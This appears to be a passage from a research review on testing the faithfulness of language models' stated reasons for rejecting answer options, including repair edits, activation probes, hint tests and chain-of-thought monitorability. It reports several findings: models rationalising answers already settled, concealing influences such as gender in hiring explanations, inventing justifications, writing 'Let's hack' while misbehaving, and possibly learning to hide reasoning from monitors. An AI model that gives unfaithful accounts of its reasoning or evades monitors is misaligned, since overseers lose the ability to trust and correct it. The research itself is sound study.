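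Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, lets us hold other circumstances fixed only as they actually were. Under this definition, the lightning and the match together are a cause, and each is part of that cause, but neither is a cause by itself. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) calculates each one's degree of responsibility as 1/2, because both must change to prevent the fire. Both definitions require edits already in the table and differ mainly in how they describe the result. However, Andreas and Guenther (2022) argue that counterfactual accounts that handle overdetermination go wrong on other cases.

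Preemption is a harder case. Halpern discusses an example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it otherwise. A model might likewise reject the bee because of the missing stinger alone, and use the wings only when asked for more reasons. Its truth table would be the same as for a model that used both to reject the bee. Halpern separates the two throws by adding a variable for whether each rock hits, then holding fixed that Billy's rock does not hit. To do the same, a tester would have to add a stinger while preventing the model from using the wings, which would require changing the model's internal processing as well as the question.

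### A repaired rival that still loses

A repair can also fail to change the choice because the chosen option has a large lead, as in the earlier example with options A, B and C. Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, measured option probabilities for three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of multiple-choice questions. On two of the sets, ARC and CommonsenseQA, the models often gave their top choice a probability close to 1.

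A tester could select questions where the model's top choice has a close rival, but has to do so separately for each model. Song and Park measured whether the probability not given to the top choice was concentrated on one option or spread among several. A question's result on this measure in one model had almost no correlation with its result in another.

The model may also ignore the repair because it contradicts what the model already knows. A model that knows when the director of *The Hole in the Wall* died might ignore an inserted sentence giving another date. Rastogi wanted to study this by comparing inserted facts with true ones, but none of the 474 questions examined allowed the comparison.

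### Edits that work for another reason

The table lists ways a repair edit can change the model's choice even if the stated reason did not influence the original answer. Some of the controls are suggestions that Rastogi's experiment did not include.

| Why the choice moves | Possible control | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| New text draws attention to the rival | An irrelevant sentence of similar length in the same place | Relevant text may draw more attention than irrelevant text |
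| The new sentence is more or less fluent than the control | A control sentence that the model finds equally predictable | Rastogi compared fluency only afterwards |
| The new fact is real evidence for the rival | A version of the fact that does not favour the rival | Rastogi's checks did not compare the fact with the question |
| The model nearly chose the rival anyway | An irrelevant sentence at the rival, and a comparison option that starts equally close | Rastogi had too few closely matched options |
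| The model prefers profiles with more biographical detail | A relevant fact that the model did not call missing | Untested in Rastogi's experiment |
| The new sentence contradicts the profile and makes the model uncertain | An irrelevant sentence that also contradicts the profile | Untested in Rastogi's experiment |
| The model treats the edit as a clue to the expected answer | None known | Any useful repair could look like a clue |

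To get real evidence, the tester could try two repairs. If the question is which film's director died later, one repair could give the rival's director a late date of death and the other an early one. If the early date also helps the rival, the gain can't come from the date making the rival a good answer. If only the late date helps, the model may just be answering the edited question correctly.

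The last cause is the hardest to control for. Both the repair and the irrelevant sentence are artificial, so general suspicion should affect them equally. But a model might infer from a conveniently supplied date that someone wants it to choose that film, which an irrelevant sentence would not suggest.

Rewording the original text helps check whether any edit at all affects the answer. *What Do Rationales Communicate?* (2026) used this check on a model that checked answers with the help of written rationales. Harmless paraphrases of the rationales changed the model's judgement of support in 1% to 4% of cases, depending on the dataset, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The study also repeated the unchanged prompts. A test of elimination reasons could paraphrase the rival's profile in the same way, without adding the missing fact.

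### Was the answer settled before the model wrote its reasons?

A reason that appears before the answer may still come too late to influence it. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for this in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, using four-option questions from MMLU-Redux, which mostly requires recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which has difficult science questions that take several steps.

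They used three methods to predict the model's final answer from part of its reasoning. The first was a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the answer from the model's activations. The second was to stop the reasoning and make the model answer immediately. The third was to have a different model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, read the text so far and identify which answer, if any, the reasoning had reached. If the probe can predict the answer well before Gemini can, the model's activations already encode an answer that its text doesn't yet show.

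On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the beginning, while the reader reached similar accuracy later. Boppana and colleagues summarised this as the average difference between the rates at which the probe's and the reader's accuracy rose, where 0 means that both rose at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so GPT-OSS showed some early commitment even on the hard questions.

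In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 responses to MMLU-Redux, the probe's confidence in the final answer was at least 90% from start to finish. One question was about the meaning of "New World Order." The model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence in B did not change. Any reasons the model gave against the other options apparently had no effect on its answer.

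Some of the reconsideration was genuine. On a Python question, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning initially favoured the answer for Python 2, then identified the question as being about Python 3, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same point. Across the MMLU-Redux responses, steps such as backtracking or reconsidering were about half as common when the probe's confidence was high throughout (0.020 per step, against 0.045 otherwise).

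In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) checked whether such early signals affect the answer. They tested five models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on four two-option tasks. A probe read the activations just before the reasoning began. Its AUC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) was above 0.9 on most tasks but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where reasoning generally helped the models more.

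They then pushed the activations towards the other answer while the model was writing. This changed the answer more often than pushing them in a random direction did, and the model sometimes invented facts to support its new answer. For one sports question, it wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found something similar for decisions about whether to use a tool. Changing the activations reversed between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and task, and the reasoning often justified the reversal.

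Cox and colleagues also found that tests that edit the reasoning text can give false positives. On questions about anachronisms, replacing the reasoning with dots changed no more than 20% of any model's answers, so the models mostly didn't need it. But replacing it with misleading reasoning changed more than half of each model's answers. A model can therefore follow reasoning that a tester plants even when its own reasoning made no difference to its answer.

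Other models settle on an answer partway through their reasoning. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) made three models answer after each sentence of their reasoning and looked for the largest jump in confidence. They kept only cases where reasoning clearly improved the answer. The jump usually came well before the end, after 13% to 23% of the reasoning for Gemma 4 and 43% to 68% for gpt-oss-20b.

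To test whether the text after the jump mattered, the researchers altered 20% of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to competition mathematics problems. The model kept its answer in 61% of runs when the altered numbers came before the jump and 95% when they came after it. With half the numbers altered, the figures were 27% and 72%. This comparison exaggerates the difference between the earlier and later text, because the earlier text could still support the original answer when the later text was altered. Later text can still have some influence, since the answer changed in 28% of runs when half the numbers after the jump were altered.

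Other evidence suggests that models sometimes decide late. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied models that choose whether to act or abstain. Three quarters of the way through the reasoning, a probe still predicted the decision no better than a method that used only the text, with an AUC of 0.64 to 0.68. The probe's AUC reached 0.976 at the end, but by then the activations may have contained information copied from the written reasoning. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, models could give the right answer after one step in less than 5% of the arithmetic problems they eventually solved.

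Early commitment seems most likely on questions a model can answer from memory, which include many multiple-choice questions. A tester can check for it by asking for an answer before any reasoning, and again just before and just after the sentence that rejects the rival option. If the rival's log-odds do not change across that sentence, the sentence probably had no immediate effect.

The model may have rejected the bee because of its missing stinger before writing anything, then reported that reason accurately. A repair edit could then correctly show that the stinger mattered, even if the sentence about it had no influence on the answer. A successful repair is therefore not evidence that the written reasoning produced the answer.

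### Confirmation bias

A model's first inclination can also affect which eliminations it writes. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on questions about common sense, facts and mathematics. They treated the probabilities $p_i$ that a model gave the $n$ options without reasoning as its initial beliefs, and measured how uncertain it was by the normalised entropy:

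$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \ln p_i$$

The uncertainty score is 0 when the model puts all its probability on one option and 1 when it considers every option equally likely. The main analysis uses Mistral-7B on CommonsenseQA. When the model started out more certain, it wrote less, focused on the answer it supported and gave fewer reasons for rejecting the others. It was also more likely to argue for its original answer. Wan and colleagues report similar patterns in other settings.

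These are correlations between averages over groups of questions, which are usually stronger than correlations between individual questions. They also don't show that the initial belief caused the difference, since an easy question could make the model confident and its explanation short.

In a second experiment, Wan and colleagues had one model answer questions using reasoning written by another. They chose questions where that reasoning supported a different answer from the one the answering model initially preferred. The table shows how often the answering model followed the reasoning, grouped by how certain it had been of its initial answer.

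| Questions | Model answering | Certain | In between | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | OLMo2-7B | 50% | 64% | 78% |
| CommonsenseQA | Mistral-7B | 51% | 72% | 83% |
| Social IQa | OLMo2-7B | 42% | 43% | 57% |
| Social IQa | Mistral-7B | 38% | 57% | 70% |

A tester who relies on reasons the model gives unprompted may therefore get a biased sample. Models seem to rule out options explicitly more often when they are uncertain, which is also when an edit can most easily change their choice. A high success rate on those questions might not apply to questions where the model was confident and wrote little about the alternatives.

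Wan and colleagues also measured how strongly different features of the reasoning were associated with its effect on the answer's probability. How well the reasoning explained the chosen option was consistently more important than how much it explained or ruled out the others. This is only weak evidence about any particular elimination.

### A second answer is a second decision

Even with perfect controls, the repair edit tests a second decision, which may have different causes from the first. For example, a model might first answer "fly" from memory and compare the features only after the added stinger makes the description unfamiliar.

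This problem is worse when the tester has to make several repairs. Once the specimen gains both a stinger and four wings, it matches a bee in every listed feature, so almost any competent model would change its answer. We would learn that the model can recognise a bee, but little about why it rejected that answer before.

Rastogi compares this with an experiment in which researchers asked people to choose between two photographs of faces, then handed them the one they had not chosen. At most 26% noticed, and the others explained a choice they had not made. A model asked about an earlier answer could also build a reason from the information in front of it, and might then act on that reason when the tester repairs the question.

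Examining the model's internals during the first answer could help, for example by showing whether information about the stinger affected the bee's score. Asking the question in more forms would show how generally the model uses the stinger, but each repetition would still be a separate decision from the first answer.

### Letters, positions and probabilities

Models respond to the labels on the options as well as their content. Yang, Jian and Li (2025), in *Option Symbol Matters*, changed only the labels, for example from A, B, C and D to i, ii, iii and iv. The gap between a model's best and worst accuracy was about 10 percentage points on average. The largest gap was for Mistral-7B, which scored 80.4% with letters and 54.5% with Roman numerals on a set of reading questions. The researchers traced the effect to a few components that attended mainly to the labels. Disabling them slightly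 improved accuracy.

Rastogi's models also chose some letters more often than others, and Llama-3.1-8B accounted for most of the imbalance. The option order was random for each question but the same in all its versions, so a preference for B could not by itself create a difference between the repair and the irrelevant sentence. It could still bring an option labelled B close to being chosen, so that a smaller effect would be enough to make the model choose it. A letter preference can also distort a comparison between the rival and the unmentioned option on any single question, because they have different letters, and random ordering balances this out only over many questions. With four options, the tester could put each option in every position once and average the results.

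The verdict can also depend on how the model's answer is measured. In Rastogi's experiment, letter probabilities and written choices gave different results for the effect of location. Rastogi also cites earlier work in which the most probable first token differed from the written answer more than 60% of the time on one set of subjective questions.

*Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models* (2026) suggests that the two readouts can rely on different information. It tested models on predicting how customers respond to coupons and what they buy. Most of the models trained to write a rationale before deciding largely stopped using one informative feature of the input when they wrote one. Only 17% of the rationales on one dataset, and 0.2% on another, mentioned that feature. Writing two to four sentences also concentrated the probability on one decision. A probability read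 after the reasoning may therefore be too close to 0 or 1 to show a small effect, but one read before the reasoning may reflect a different decision process.

### How many changed answers are enough?

Small tests can easily miss a real effect. Suppose that on five questions the model switches to the rival only after the repair, and on none only after the irrelevant sentence. The exact McNemar test, which uses only these changed pairs, then gives

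$$p = 2 \times \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^5 = 0.0625$$

Six such questions give a p-value of $2 \times (1/2)^6 \approx 0.031$. So even with no result in the opposite direction, a tester needs at least six changed pairs to get below the usual threshold of 0.05. The less conservative mid-p version needs five. If the tester makes twelve comparisons, as Rastogi did, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/12, which takes at least nine changed pairs under the exact test.

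In Rastogi's main result, about 380 questions produced 32 informative pairs, so at that rate six pairs would take about 71 usable questions. Only about a third of the attempted questions were usable, so about 220 would have to be attempted. Even then, with the observed ratio of 25 to 7, the chance that all six pairs would favour the repair is $(25/32)^6$, or about 23%, so most tests of that size would miss an effect as large as the one Rastogi found. A nonsignificant result from a few dozen questions is therefore no evidence that the model's reasons were unfaithful.

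### What a test should report

Readers need the following information to judge a result:

- How the tester obtained the reasons, and every objection the model gave to the rival, including those the edit did not repair.
- Which option the tester expected to gain, recorded before asking again.
- The full text of the repair and control edits, how fluent each is, and whether the new fact also helps answer the question.
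- The probabilities of the chosen option, the rival and any comparison option before the edit.
- How often answers change when the tester repeats the question or harmlessly rewords it.
- The model's answer before it writes any reasoning.
- Results for written choices and probabilities separately, the order and labels of the options, and the error rate of any program that reads the answers.
- The number of changed pairs in each direction, the size of the effect with its uncertainty, and how many comparisons the tester made.

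## How much of a model's reasoning does a passed test make visible?

Suppose that adding a stinger to the description makes "bee" more likely and none of the controls has the same effect. This is the best result an elimination test can give. The conclusion that we now know why the model answered "fly" contains four separate claims, and the test supports some of them better than others.

| Claim | In the arthropod question | Does a passed test support it? | What else a tester would need |
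|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity: the choice responds to what the reason cites | Adding a stinger favours the bee | Yes, for this reason and this question | The same result on other questions, to generalise |
| Influence: the reason affected the original answer | The missing stinger counted against the bee the first time | Only indirectly | A change inside the model while it answers the original question |
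| Completeness: the model stated everything that mattered | Only legs, eyes and stinger played a part | No | Edits to whatever the model did not mention |
| Computation: the text describes how the model reached the answer | The model checked for a stinger, found none and dropped the bee | No | A trace of the model's internal steps |

### Sensitivity, influence and computation

For some purposes, faithfulness requires only sensitivity. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats a self-description as faithful if it is consistent with the model's behaviour on other inputs. On this view, "not a bee, because it has no stinger" is partly a prediction about how the model will classify specimens with stingers, which a passed test confirms. But the paper lists descriptions of behaviour separately from descriptions of internal mechanisms, and a repair edit tests only behaviour.

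Inferring influence from sensitivity requires assuming that the model decided the original and edited questions in the same way. A researcher could get more direct evidence by leaving the original question unchanged, finding the activations that represent the missing stinger, and changing them while the model answers. If "bee" then became more likely, the missing stinger had counted against it in the original answer. None of the studies described so far did this for an elimination reason.

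Evidence about the computation is even harder to get from edits. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Lindsey and colleagues, who looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku to trace how it added 36 and 59. The model combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table, which handled "a number near 36 plus a number near 60". When asked how it got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. Changing 59 to 69 would change the correct answer from 95 to 105 under either method, so the edit couldn't show which one the model used.

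A model might check the description for a stinger, find none, and rule out the bee, as its text implies. Or it might compare the whole description with a general impression of bees that includes a stinger. In both cases, adding a stinger to the description would make the model more likely to answer "bee".

Barez and colleagues require the text to give a correct but simplified account of the causes, leaving out causally unimportant detail. By that standard, a short sentence about a stinger could accurately describe a very large computation. To show that it does, we would need evidence that some part of the model represents the missing stinger and that this part lowers the bee's score.

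### What the model leaves out

A model can respond to every reason it states and still be influenced by something it never mentions. The invented model gives each option a point for each matching feature, so the fly has 3 points and the bee has 2. Suppose a professor's remark in favour of the fly adds 2 points to its score, and the model doesn't mention the remark. The fly's lead grows from 1 point to 3.

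Adding a stinger gives the bee a point and takes one from the fly, which cuts the fly's lead by 2 with or without the professor's remark. The remark adds the same amount to the fly's score in every version of the question, so it cancels out of the content effect. The model would therefore get identical results on all three repairs whether or not the professor influenced it. But the remark still affects the answer, because it keeps the fly 1 point ahead after the stinger is added, when the bee would otherwise lead by 1.

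A tester could find a remark's influence on the answer by deleting the remark, but would have to think of doing so. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) describes a realistic case from earlier work by Matton and colleagues. GPT-3.5 had to choose the more qualified of two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' genders, it chose the older candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations often credited age and personal traits, but never gender.

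In one of those explanations, the model said it preferred the younger woman because only her profile mentioned problem-solving skills. This is in effect a reason for rejecting the man, and a tester could remove it by adding the same skills to his profile. The model might well become more likely to choose him, which would show that the skills mattered but not whether gender did too.

Luo and colleagues call an explanation incomplete if it omits something that influenced the answer, and unsound if it cites something that did not. ("Unsound" here does not mean factually wrong.) On 100 questions from a test of social bias, they measured how much each detail affected Qwen3.5-27B's answers and how often its explanations credited that detail. By their threshold, the explanations gave too little credit to 12 details and too much to 25. They standardised both measures within each question, so these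 counts are relative, and some of the 25 details may have had a modest effect on the answers.

Repair edits can reveal reasons like the 25, which the model states but barely uses. The tester edits only the stated reasons, so these edits can't reveal the 12, which the model leaves out. Hint tests can reveal reasons the model leaves out but not stated reasons it doesn't use, so neither kind of test can replace the other.

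Luo and colleagues deal with omissions by changing the question rather than the explanation. A second model finds the details the explanation did not credit and deletes them from the question, and the first model then answers the shortened question in a new conversation. This reduced the number of under-credited details from 12 to 6 for Qwen3.5-27B. The number did not fall for the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, because that model credited different details from one run to the next.

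A tester could use this method to look for omitted influences. If the bee's log-odds changed after the tester deleted every detail the model hadn't mentioned, at least one of those details probably mattered. However, deleting one detail can change the meaning of the others, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge. Deletion also can't remove an influence that isn't in the text of the question, such as a habit of picking the last option.

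Other recent work has found omissions without planting anything. In one case from *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash attributed its answer to a single paragraph of the source text, although removing any paragraph changed the answer. The paper treats this as the model's mistake about itself, not as deliberate concealment.

### Is an incomplete explanation unfaithful?

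Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that researchers have confused incomplete explanations with false ones. A short text has to leave out most of what happens inside a model, so omitting a hint does not make the rest of the text false. In their hint tests on three small models, at least 80% of the chains of thought failed to mention the hint that had changed the answer. But many of those same chains passed other tests. In some settings, for example, replacing the reasoning with dots changed more than half of the answers.

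They also found that a hint can act through reasoning that never mentions it. The professor's remark might lead the model to look harder for objections to the bee, and the objection it finds, the missing stinger, might then lower the bee's score. In that case, the stated reason would be true but incomplete, because the missing stinger did influence the answer but the model left out the remark that led it to look for objections.

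Their evidence that models would disclose more if they wrote more is weaker. They sampled many chains of thought for each question and estimated the chance that at least one in a group would mention the hint. For the professor's remark, this chance was close to 90% for Gemma-3-4B with groups of 16, and below 50% for the other two models. For hints in the form of metadata or visual marks, larger groups made little difference. Even the 90% is less impressive than it looks. If each chain had only a 13.4% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance for a group of 16 would be

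$$1 - (1 - 0.134)^{16} \approx 0.90$$

A user normally reads one chain of thought, not 16. Zaman and Srivastava are right that an omission doesn't refute the stated reasons, but someone who wants to know whether gender affected a hiring decision can't find out from a chain of thought that leaves gender out.

### Can a reader tell which steps mattered?

Even if the text contains every reason that mattered, a reader may not be able to pick them out. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of each step in a chain of thought. They stopped the model before a step, had it finish its reasoning 50 times, and recorded how often it reached its original answer. They then did the same from just after the step. The difference is the step's advantage:

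$$A(s, a) = Q(s, a) - V(s)$$

Here $V(s)$ is the probability of reaching the original answer from the text so far, $s$, and $Q(s, a)$ is that probability after the model adds step $a$. Du and colleagues called a step consequential if it changed the probability by more than 10 percentage points, with at least 95% confidence.

The study used 180 mathematics problems, with ten solutions to each from Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Only about 2% of the smallest model's steps were consequential, and their wording didn't distinguish them from the others. In one geometry solution, the model twice checked for an error. A general doubt about how it had set up the problem changed nothing, but a similar doubt about the coordinates of one point raised the probability from about 52% to 94%, because it led the model to find a wrong sign.

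Du and colleagues then asked other language models to judge from the text alone which steps were consequential. The best untrained judge scored about a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Training the judges on such measurements helped, but mostly for solutions that ended in a wrong answer. The table shows the trained judges' results on the smallest model's solutions. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect and chance is about 0.02.

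| Measure | Solutions with a wrong answer | Solutions with a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Judges' score | 0.28–0.30 | 0.065–0.10 |
| Highest score the noise allows | About 0.6 | 0.51–0.64 |
| Consequential steps among the 0.5% ranked highest | 55–60% | 8–16% |

Part of the difference may be because the consequential step in wrong solutions was often the one that stated the final answer, and a judge can recognise that step without understanding the rest of the solution.

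Advantage also measures only one kind of importance. A step that the model would have written nearly every time has almost no advantage, even if the answer depends on it. "Not a bee, because bees have a stinger" could easily be such a step, so a low advantage would not show that the missing stinger was irrelevant, and a repair edit might find a clear effect. But the study shows that testers shouldn't choose which elimination reasons to repair by how decisive they sound.

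In a further experiment, Du and colleagues added a cue to 100 moral questions about everyday disputes. The share of the 1.7-billion-parameter model's responses that contained at least one consequential step fell from 58% without the cue to 15% with it. The cue apparently settled most answers in advance, so the arguments that followed rarely changed which answer the model was likely to give.

### Thinking text and final answers

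Many reasoning models write a long chain of thought and then a separate answer for the user, which may explain the choice again. A model's reasons for rejecting the other options can appear in either text. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) extended the keyword count from the hint tests described earlier to show which of the two texts mentioned the hint in each of 10,506 cases where a model had followed it.

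| Chain of thought mentions the hint | Final answer mentions the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 32.4% |
| Yes | No | 55.4% |
| No | Yes | 0.5% |
| No | No | 11.8% |

The share of cases in which the chain of thought mentioned the hint but the final answer did not ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. Not all of these omissions are selective. Young read more than 60 cases and found that the most common pattern was a single-letter final answer, which leaves out every reason, not just the hint. The keyword search for mentions of the hint is also crude, because some keywords, such as "source" and "pattern", could easily appear by chance in a chain of thought thousands of words long.

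Cases in which the final answer gives a new reason are more troubling. On a question about diabetic patients with urinary catheters, DeepSeek-R1 reasoned in its chain of thought that high blood sugar promotes bacterial growth, which supported option B, but the hint favoured D. Its final answer was D, and it gave a reason that was not in the chain of thought: diabetic patients produce more dilute urine, so fewer minerals build up on the catheter.

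A tester who collected reasons only from final answers would test this reason, and could even get a positive result. Testers should therefore record which text each reason came from and, where they can, test the reasons in the chain of thought. But as Young points out, the chain of thought is also generated text, not a direct record of the model's computation.

### Is incomplete reasoning still useful?

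Researchers disagree about how far to rely on reasoning text with these defects. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, is among the more optimistic. It gave models questions that they could answer only with clues. According to METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025), when a model needed a chain of thought to use a clue, the text almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to notice that the model had used it. The reasoning could therefore be informative even if it was not a full account.

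*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes tasks that a model can't do without writing out its reasoning from tasks on which it merely tends to do so. On the first kind, some of the information the model uses has to pass through the text. Models have also written openly about misbehaving, with phrases such as "Let's hack", so a system that reads the text can catch some misconduct even though the text is incomplete.

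Korbak and colleagues call this opportunity fragile. Training that rewards only correct answers may let the text drift away from readable language, and training that rewards reasoning for looking good may teach models to hide things. New kinds of models might reason without writing. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), monitorability was lower in GPT-6 Astra than in its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

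The strongest warning came from the first version of *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez and colleagues, 2025), which argued that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability, and that professionals in fields such as medicine and law could trust a convincing one too much. The 2026 version estimates that 21.7% of 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought made claims that depend on the text being faithful. The figure is approximate because GPT-4o classified the papers from excerpts.

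The two camps disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Barez and colleagues recommend that people keep using chains of thought for communication and monitoring, while Korbak and colleagues warn that harmless-looking text is not strong evidence of safety. They differ mainly in what they want the text to do. A monitor that finds "Let's hack" can raise an alarm without knowing what else influenced the model. But someone who reads a hiring explanation to check that gender played no part needs the explanation to be complete, and no number of successful repairs can show that it is.

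Some researchers would measure monitorability directly instead of testing faithfulness. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes scoring legibility, which is roughly whether a reader can follow the text, and coverage, which is roughly whether the text contains the reasoning needed for the answer. This takes less work than editing questions and asking them again. But these scores would not replace an elimination test, because a text could score well on both and still include reasons against the bee that had no effect on the answer.

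### Larger models and open-ended tasks

Rastogi's repair experiment used models of at most 14 billion parameters and questions with four or six options. The method should carry over to larger models more easily than the numerical results. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) changed the inputs to eight Claude, GPT and Gemini models and compared the effects with the three factors that each model cited as most important. When the models recommended advisors, how often they cited a factor about matched its measured influence. When they screened prompts for risks, the category they cited most was not the most influential one. The paper concludes that an explanation is best treated as a set of testable claims.

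The results don't follow a simple trend with model size, so we can't use size to predict them for frontier models. Lanham and colleagues found that larger models were less faithful on most tasks, whereas size explained almost none of the variation in Young's hint tests. Du and colleagues found that their 8-billion-parameter model was on course for the right answer from the first step in 39% of its solutions, compared with 25% for the smallest model. They infer that larger models have effectively solved more problems before they start writing. But they measured this by letting the model finish its reasoning, so the larger model may have been more reliable at working problems out in writing.

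Frontier models may also be harder to influence. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* quotes Anthropic's observation that Claude Opus 4 used clues in the prompt much less often than earlier models, which made Anthropic's hint tests less informative, though the post's title implies that this problem is limited. Repair edits could also become less informative if stronger models ignore inserted facts more often.

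Testers of commercial models often can't see option probabilities, and may get only a summary of the chain of thought. They can estimate probabilities by asking the same question many times, but this is slow. A tester would need roughly 430 runs of each version of the question to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10% in how often a model picks the rival. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that faithfulness tests should allow for variation between runs and not treat a single output as decisive.

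Open-ended tasks have no lettered list of options, so they require a different test design. For example, a coding assistant might write that it rejected a software library because the library can't read compressed files. A tester could add a line to that library's documentation saying that it can read them, run the task many times, and count how often the assistant now chooses the library. For the content control, the tester would instead add an irrelevant line of similar length. For the location control, the tester would add the line about compressed files to another library's documentation.

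The tester no longer knows what the alternatives were. In a multiple-choice question, anyone can see that the model gave no reason against the beetle. The coding assistant may have considered and rejected a dozen libraries without naming them, or may never have thought of the best one, and its text would look the same. If most of the rejected options are unknown, the tester also can't measure whether a repair helps one of them more than the others. Over a long task, one early change can alter everything the assistant reads afterwards, so a different final choice may have little to do with the reason the tester repaired.

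Multiple-choice questions may understate how much written reasons matter. Korbak and colleagues note that most faithfulness tests use simple question answering, where a model often doesn't need to write anything to find the answer. A long engineering task may be impossible without written reasoning, so an early reason for rejecting an approach could affect every later step. A repair edit could test whether it does, one reason at a time.
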